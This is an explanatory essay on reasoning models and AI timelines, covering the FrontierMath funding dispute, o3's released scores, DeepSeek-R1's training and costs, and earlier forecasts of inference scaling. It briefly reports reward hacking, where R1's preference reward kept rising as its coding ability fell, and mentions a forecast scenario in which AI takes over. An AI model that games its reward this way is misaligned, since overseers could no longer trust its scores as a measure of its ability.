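OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but the public didn't know this until the day of the o3 announcement. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Meyer (2025) recounts in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had ruled out earlier disclosure. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said the company had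 agreed verbally not to train on them.

Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, stating that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising and whose solutions it would withhold. Epoch AI had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only just before the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them consistently.

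Gary Marcus, a prominent AGI sceptic, accused OpenAI of arranging the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to AGI than it was. He wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained on the FrontierMath material, directly or indirectly. Meyer asked OpenAI about this and had received no answer when he published. But Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said on social media that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and that it had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data.

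The crudest misuse would have been training on the answers. A developer could also run many experimental models on the problems and keep whichever methods scored best, which would raise the score without breaking a promise not to train on them. McAleese's denial covers both, though outsiders can't check it. The gap of only about six weeks between the benchmark's launch and the o3 announcement supports him to some extent. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the 25% score was legitimate but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 itself.

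### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, now called o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes OpenAI described. The released model could handle images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less compute available for thinking. OpenAI also hadn't trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although it had probably seen some of the public puzzles on the internet.

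The released o3 solved 41% of the semi-private puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, compared with 76% and 88% for the preview. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize introduced in March, o3 scored below 3% at the low and medium settings. Chollet had expected a score under 30% even with high compute.

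The released o3 used less inference-time compute than the o3 preview, was trained differently and was tuned for product use, so its lower score can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Its 53% at the medium setting was still far above o1-preview's 18%, and ARC Prize called o3 at that setting the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

FrontierMath shows a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, with the released o3 scoring about 10%. The TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana didn't conclude that OpenAI had lied, because OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that roughly matches Epoch AI's. The 25% was probably an upper bound from a version with more compute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and that OpenAI tested o3 on 180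 problems while Epoch AI used 290. Ten per cent was still about five times what any rival model had scored when OpenAI announced o3 in December. But Epoch AI's run couldn't settle the question of OpenAI's access to the benchmark, because OpenAI already had the solutions to most of its problems.

At the April launch, OpenAI (2025) said it had raised both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. This increase is the most important number for the scaling argument. OpenAI's researchers put the increase in training compute at more than tenfold, according to VentureBeat, and the livestream chart shows o3 at ten times o1.

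The tenfold increase probably applies to RL alone. Epoch AI reasons that the earliest version of o1 on the chart had a thousandth of the finished model's compute and could already solve a quarter of the AIME problems. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, would have solved almost none of them. If RL was a small part of o1's training compute, a tenfold increase in RL may have added little to the total.

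OpenAI also made a more informative comparison, saying that o3 outperformed o1 at the same price and response time. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better model rather than from more thinking. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, a useful improvement but a much smaller one than the benchmark scores suggest.

### The evidence in January 2025

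By January 2025, people deciding whether to shorten their timelines had two results from the new method, 14 weeks apart. The second, o3, showed that OpenAI could quickly repeat o1's gain at least once, on tests where o1 had left plenty of room for improvement. This mattered because o1 alone could have been a single jump. ARC Prize had verified one of o3's most striking scores. But the public didn't yet know how much more training compute o3 had used, so nobody outside OpenAI could place it on the training curve or work out the return on the extra compute.

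Forecasts moved very little. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* found that the median date for "strong AGI" on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had dropped by about a year to mid-2031, but it had varied between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. A similar market on Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029. The essay suggests that forecasters had partly expected reasoning models, since neither chains of thought nor RL was new. If so, they considered such models about as likely to arrive if timelines were long as if they were short.

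In a comment on that essay, the writer Gwern said he thought most people were missing the point of o1, which he compared to AlphaGo Zero's training loop. He suggested that o1's solutions, with the dead ends removed, could become training data for o3, and that this might explain why OpenAI's staff were optimistic. But he allowed that the method might be "one weird trick" that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to normal. He wanted to see skills transfer to very different tasks before ruling that out.

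It was unclear how far the curve would continue. Epoch AI estimated later in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute overall, about fourfold a year. Developers might run short of suitable problems even sooner. It was also unclear how much compute development took in total, because a company may need many experiments to find problems and rewards that work, and a chart of the final run doesn't include them.

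The headline scores were least informative about ordinary work, because they came from mathematics, programming contests, multiple-choice science and grid puzzles, which all have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well the training would carry over to fuzzier tasks. In OpenAI's own comparison from September 2024, people didn't prefer o1-preview's answers on some language tasks, which was an early reason for doubt.

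## DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. R1 scored about as well as o1 on most published tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek first described how it had trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September, *Nature* published a fuller account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Together, the two papers answer many of the questions OpenAI had left open about how to train a model like o1.

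### R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for an experimental model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that examples of human reasoning would limit what the model tried.

The prompt told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, and to mark where each began and ended. A program checked every attempt and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The model also got a reward for following the format. DeepSeek didn't use another AI model to judge the reasoning, since long RL training tends to teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

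Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier ones soon levelled off above 90%.

The answers also grew longer during training. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates from DeepSeek's chart that they averaged about 4,000 tokens over the whole run and about 8,000 by the end. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek emphasises that it never taught the model to do this, and the reward had no term for length. But DeepSeek did set the maximum length, and when it doubled that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both answer length and accuracy jumped.

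### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's RL algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the RL term for the model in training, and "group relative" means that the algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same question. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G$.
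3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Training changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then favours the two correct answers, including every token of the reasoning that led to them. The algorithm has no information about which reasoning steps helped.

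If all four answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Subtracting the mean leaves 0 for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the question, however much compute it used on the attempts. It also learns nothing if all four answers are right. (The standard deviation is 0 in both cases, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

A rare correct answer has a strong effect. If only one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets about −0.26.

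The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one update:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Once this ratio has moved outside a band around 1 in the rewarded direction, the clip removes the incentive to push it further. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, with strength $\beta$. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could change a great deal over the run.

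An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This additional model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and the prediction is particularly hard when the model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it is simpler and needs less compute.

The all-wrong case helps to explain why the method needs a good base model. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer only about 15% of the time. If the chance is 15.6%, which was R1-Zero's starting average on AIME, the group will contain one about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's early attempts used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL worked once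 DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters and above, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

### The additional stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions and at ordinary writing. DeepSeek therefore used four further stages to make R1:

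1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran RL on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and combined them with examples of writing and other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a final stage of RL on both reasoning problems and general requests. For the general requests, AI models trained on preference and safety judgements provided the reward.

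The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
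| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference in open-ended tasks) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

RL alone produced nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. The extra training stages mainly turned R1-Zero into a usable product, though they also helped a lot with programming contests. On GPQA, R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A longer trial showed clear reward hacking, as the preference score kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems.

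On AIME 2025, a test too recent to have leaked into R1's training data, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with published scores for both models, and o1 led on six. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, a difference that Epoch AI attributes mostly to OpenAI's profit margin.

### Distillation into smaller models

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. It did not train these models with RL.

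The smallest model trained on R1's reasoning scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on GPQA. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, it scored only 47.0%, so the small model gained far more from copying R1's reasoning than from its own RL.

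Once one strong model could reason well, distillation could spread that ability to other models with little compute. Epoch AI noted that this gives OpenAI a reason to hide o1's chains of thought. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can't advance the frontier by itself. DeepSeek concluded that further progress would probably still require stronger base models and more RL.

### What the stated cost leaves out

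DeepSeek didn't state the cost of the RL in January, but the September supplement put it at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000.

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model. Epoch AI calculates that pretraining V3-Base took about 2.66 million H800-hours, or $5.3 million. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and research. DeepSeek ran preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips, and abandoned several approaches, including a tree search modelled on AlphaGo. DeepSeek found the search difficult to scale because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. A company that copied the published recipe could skip many of those experiments, so $294,000 is closer to the cost of repeating the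 final stages than of inventing them.

In January, Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain V3-Base. It based the estimate on the number of training steps, answers per step, answer length and model size. DeepSeek hadn't published the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used a figure from the company's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and called it the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

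The real figure was 32 questions with 16 answers each. R1-Zero therefore learned from about 5 million answers, where Epoch AI had assumed more than 500 million. If Epoch's other assumptions hold, the compute falls to around 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. However, R1-Zero used 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining, and all the stages of R1 together used 5.5%. The gap is probably because RL keeps chips much less busy than pretraining does, for instance while they wait for the longest answers to finish.

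Chip time is the better measure of what DeepSeek paid. By that measure, the company could have increased its RL spending about 18-fold before it matched its pretraining spending, whereas the 20% estimate implies a fivefold increase. That January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that every company was still spending little on RL.

### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero's rise on AIME could mean that RL taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that RL made it reliably solve problems V3-Base could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem.

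Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To reduce noise, they generate $n$ attempts per problem, count the number $c$ that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average this over all the problems.

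To see why the measure is useful, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in open models from the Qwen and Llama families, in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. The following results are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

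| RL steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model also solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, because an AIME answer is only a number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution for most of them. Unlike the RL-trained version, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$.

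This is good evidence that the RL in these experiments mostly improved reliability, but weaker evidence that it narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the problems in the table, and models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model also solved one that its base model never did.

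The experiments also can't establish what happened in R1. The models were much smaller than V3-Base, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. A direct test would compare V3-Base and R1-Zero over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model could surpass its base model with much more RL. They found a small improvement at high $k$ when they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32.

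Researchers who disagree argue that longer or better-designed training does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that a curriculum can do this. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and adds harder ones as the model improves. There is good reason to expect this to help under GRPO, because a problem provides no signal until the model can solve it occasionally. Success with a curriculum would be compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, because they tested the methods of early 2025 and called for better ones.

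DeepSeek's own position is closer to theirs than the excitement about R1-Zero might suggest. Guo and colleagues say pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it. Some of that potential may have come from other AI models. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately train V3-Base on synthetic data, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version, so RL can improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

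Better reliability would still be valuable, because outside competitions there is rarely a judge to pick out the one correct answer among 256. Choosing the most common answer helps little when most attempts fail. DeepSeek found that doing this with 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. An improvement in reliability on short problems could therefore look like a new ability on long ones, including the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

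For timelines, the dispute is mainly about what further progress would require. If RL can only make a model reliable at what its base model sometimes gets right, gains will eventually depend on better pretraining. That limit may be some way off, since for every RL algorithm Yue and colleagues tested, the trained model's success rate in one attempt was still over 40 percentage points below the base model's in 256 attempts. If RL can go beyond the base model, as it did when AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, gains could continue without a larger pretraining run.

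### What R1 added to the timeline question

R1 showed that a good reasoning model didn't require a secret or elaborate technique. It was trained with a simple reward and wrote a single long chain of thought for each problem, and it matched o1 without the guided search that Chollet had suspected in o3. DeepSeek caught up only four months after o1-preview, with a final training cost that many companies and some universities could afford.

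Other researchers quickly reproduced the approach. By April 2025, Yue and colleagues could test models from several open projects that had applied similar RL to mathematics and programming. Nvidia and Microsoft also trained reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that RL used less than 1% of the original base model's pretraining compute for Nvidia's model and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's. In September, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that researchers were extending R1's methods beyond mathematics and code (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

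All this made it more likely that reasoning models would improve rapidly in 2025, because more people could start working on the method without OpenAI's permission or budget. Forecasters who had thought o1 might be a one-off, or that one company might control the technique, had reason to shorten their timelines somewhat.

But the low initial cost of RL is weak evidence about how far it scales, because the first increases would cost little either way. The copies don't help much, because most of them used small models. Nvidia and Microsoft had also fine-tuned theirs on reasoning written by R1 and o3-mini, respectively, which makes the RL stage look cheaper than it would be for a developer with no model to imitate. R1-Zero provides one training curve, mostly from problems with checkable answers, and its score ended at 78% on a test with a maximum of 100%.

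Epoch AI thinks that most of the work in making R1 was developing a strong, cheap and fast base model, which DeepSeek had already done during 2024. The low cost of the final stage therefore doesn't mean that the next improvement will be cheap, particularly if it needs a better base model.

DeepSeek found two obstacles to RL outside mathematics and programming contests. In software engineering, checking an attempt takes so long that the company did little RL, and R1 scored only 7 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified. In writing, no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Guo and colleagues call scaling pure RL on such tasks an open challenge, and for these tasks they trained R1 on human-made examples and ran only a few hundred steps of RL.

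## What short-timeline arguments said about longer thinking before 2024

The idea that a model does better when it thinks longer was several years old when OpenAI released o1. Researchers had measured the effect in board games, and in 2023 two papers estimated it for language models. But few forecasts of the arrival of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) relied on this idea. Only one of the five best-known discussions from 2020 to 2023 included a prediction of when developers would turn to longer thinking.

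### The Hex experiments

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the game Hex to measure how far compute during play can replace compute during training. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 AI players with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

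During training, every player searched 64 positions per move. Jones then let players trained on a 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move, without further training. Larger searches made them stronger, so he could work out which combinations of training and search produced equally strong players.

For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could manage with about 15 times less search. In the other direction, a player with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times as much search to keep up. Fifteen is about 1.2 OOMs, so if $T$ is training compute and $I$ is compute per move, equally strong players lie roughly on the curve

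$$T^{1.2} \times I = \text{constant}$$

At that rate, replacing a hundredfold of training takes about 225 times as much search.

Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute were so easy to exchange, because compute during play had seemed much cheaper. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

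Training uses far more compute than a single search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fitted a new curve to Jones's measurements, puts the compute for one of his smaller networks at about 4 million FLOP per position, so a 512-position search takes about 2 billion FLOP. Jones allowed training runs on the 9×9 board to use up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough for about 50 million of those searches. Extra search therefore takes much less compute than extra training for one difficult move, but over enough moves it uses more compute than it saves in training.

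The exchange rate also depends on how good the player already is. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, repeated and extended the experiment. Weak players needed about 1.6 OOMs of extra search to replace one OOM of training. For strong players, 1.1 OOMs of search replaced 1.6 of training, and at perfect play no further trade was possible. Hex is also an unusually easy game to search, because the program knows the rules exactly and can tell who has won.

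### A scale for the forecasts

Four grades are enough to compare what forecasters did with this idea:

- Absent: inference compute is only a cost of running the finished model, or doesn't appear.
- Mentioned: the author expects longer thinking to improve answers, but gives neither a size nor a date.
- Quantified: the author estimates how large the effect is.
- Dated: the author says when developers will start to rely on it.

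A forecast can quantify how well longer thinking works without giving a date for when developers will use it, or give a date without quantifying the effect.

### Forecasts built around training compute

Much of the later work started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute training a transformative model would take. She based the estimates on biological quantities, such as the amount of computation the brain does, and projected when developers could afford that much compute.

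Tom Davidson, a colleague who built on her work, describes the approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In this framework, capabilities rise with training compute and with work on better algorithms. Inference compute comes in as a property of the model, roughly what it needs to match the brain second for second. A common median estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A developer in this framework can't make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think longer, so the grade is absent. (A passing remark elsewhere in Cotra's long report might raise that to mentioned, but it wouldn't change how the forecast works.)

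According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (June 2023) estimates that it would take about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Inference compute matters here because even an AI that can do a job replaces few workers if there are only enough chips to run one copy.

Davidson calculated that renting enough chips to match the brain's rate of computation would cost about $10 an hour, so he expected AI to be cheaper than a person as soon as it could do a task. In a footnote, he allowed that AI might instead be very expensive when it could first do something valuable and get cheaper afterwards. o3's first high score on ARC-AGI fits that description fairly well.

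The report also has a section on trading training compute for inference compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer quotes Davidson as writing that the evidence supports doing this for "at least a few OOMs" (orders of magnitude). But the reviewer found the tradeoff switched off in the version of the model under review. They thought developers would certainly make this trade, and urged Davidson to switch it on because the model's results were so sensitive to it.

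Suppose, for example, that human-level AI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If longer thinking can replace two orders of magnitude of training compute, 10³⁴ FLOP is enough and the AI arrives two years earlier. But at Jones's exchange rate, each copy would use 225 times as much compute, so the same chips could run far fewer copies and automating much of the economy would take longer.

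Davidson's text quantifies the tradeoff between inference compute and training compute only loosely. It says the two can be traded over a few orders of magnitude, but doesn't give the rate. While the tradeoff was switched off in his model, it didn't affect the dates the model produced.

The reviewer came closer than Davidson to using better reasoning as an argument for short timelines. The reviewer compared chain of thought to the step from intuitive to deliberate thinking in people, and wrote that a measure of algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture it. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if some new trick of this kind brought human-level AI within a few years. But chain of thought was one of several candidates, alongside other prompting strategies and new architectures, so the reviewer was predicting that something would work and only partly predicting reasoning models.

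### Kokotajlo's dated prediction

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story that describes the state of AI year by year. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later led the work on *AI 2027*.

In the story, by 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and scaling them further looks hard. In 2024 companies train nothing substantially bigger. The companies also try having models write a "stream of consciousness", in which each step leaves notes for the next. This works much less well than hoped, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish.

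In his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that by 2025 bigger models would be out of fashion and developers would instead be interested in "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". He used "bureaucracies" to mean arrangements in which several copies of a model divide up the work. He also expected developers to train these whole systems with RL.

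Kokotajlo's prediction included a date, and the date was very accurate, since o1-preview appeared in September 2024 and most of its competitors followed in 2025. He also put the pause in model size and the turn to longer thinking in roughly the right order. He didn't estimate how much the longer thinking would help.

In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions. He said that the "notes to self" he had predicted were what people now call chain of thought, and that he thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He had wrongly expected developers to train the models on games, particularly Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also agreed that he had expected far more AI propaganda than there seems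 to have been, and that the chip shortage hadn't eased in 2024 as he had predicted.

These misses matter when judging the successful prediction, because a story with dozens of predictions is likely to contain some good ones. The prediction was also vague enough to cover both reasoning models and teams of agents. Still, Kokotajlo made it three years before o1, when most discussion of language models was about making them bigger.

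His median date for transformative AI was then around 2029, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He predicted longer thinking, but it doesn't seem to have been his main reason for the date. He took his projections of falling compute costs largely from Cotra, with some adjustments, and the useful AI assistants he imagined for 2026 also needed bigger models.

### Two estimates for language models

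By 2023, researchers had enough results from language models to estimate the tradeoff between training and inference compute directly. Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques, including tree search and generating many answers. They concluded that in most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing inference compute by one or two. Larger tradeoffs were possible in tasks that need step-by-step reasoning and in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer.

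Davidson and Villalobos then worked together on a wider survey, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which came out in December. They used a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ and given some improvement does as well as an unimproved model trained with compute $C'$, the gain is

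$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and used about 10 times the inference compute. On a mathematics benchmark, having a second model choose the best of 100 answers produced a gain of more than 26 and used about 200 times the inference compute. The gains are lower bounds because the researchers relied on published results in which a small improved model beat a larger ordinary one.

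The table gives these estimates in the same units. A lower number in the last column means inference compute is a better substitute for training.

| Task or technique | Extra inference (OOMs) | Training replaced (OOMs) | Inference per OOM of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Jones |
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 | 1–2 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Tasks that need reasoning in steps | 2–3 | about 2 | 1–1.5 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
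| Code and formal proofs | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1.3–2 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Step-by-step prompting | 1 | over 0.95 | under 1.1 | Davidson and colleagues |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | 2.3 | over 1.4 | under 1.7 | Davidson and colleagues |

The agreement is closer than one might expect between a board game and language models, though the rows aren't independent. Villalobos worked on both language-model papers, and his work with Atkinson drew on Jones's experiment. A later comparison supports the estimate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. With a tenth of the training compute, they needed 1.6 million tokens where the larger models needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 OOMs.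 (MIRI gives 1.4, but its token counts imply the lower figure. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a smaller model usually spends less on each one.)

Both papers quantified the effect of longer thinking, but neither gave a date for human-level AI. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer cheaper models to the public and keep more capable, expensive versions for themselves or a few customers. A company could then use the expensive versions to speed up its own AI research. They also thought human-level AI might need much less training than people assumed if it used more computing power each time it ran.

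They foresaw less of how the method would develop. Of their five techniques, chain of thought was the only one they gave no estimate for. They also thought combining techniques would save at most about two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, because most would interfere with one another.

Davidson and colleagues came closer to describing how reasoning models are trained. Their survey includes a method in which a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checks the solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Combining this with step-by-step reasoning gives a simple method similar to the one DeepSeek used to train R1. Davidson and colleagues predicted that people would keep combining such methods, and they left open how large the total gain could become.

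### Whether authors with longer timelines expected it too

A sceptic could accept all this and reply that people who expected long timelines knew the same facts and would also have predicted longer thinking, so its arrival isn't evidence for either side.

People with both short and long timelines had access to the evidence. Jared Kaplan, lead author of a 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones measure the trade-off between training and play. Davidson thanked Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner for feedback on his report, about a year before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. But he also thanked Cotra and Ege Erdil, and Erdil has since argued that transformative AI is probably decades away. An acknowledgement doesn't show that someone read the section on inference compute or agreed with it.

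In a later comment on his story, Kokotajlo wrote that many readers with timelines of 20 years or more had thought it seemed about right. These readers apparently found a turn to longer thinking by 2025 consistent with long timelines. Kokotajlo answered that they hadn't noticed how advanced the AI in the story already was. He asked them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up its own research, or to take over, and that the AI in the story didn't already have in at least a weak form.

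That challenge is reasonable, but it concerns the whole story, which includes longer thinking as well as other elements, such as AI assistants that work well across many tasks. He also told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of 2021. If that step was obvious, someone with a long timeline should also have given it a high probability.

The sceptic is mostly right about the mechanism. The estimates of the exchange rate don't depend on when transformative AI will arrive, and anyone who accepted them should have expected developers to spend more on inference once it became the cheaper way to improve a model.

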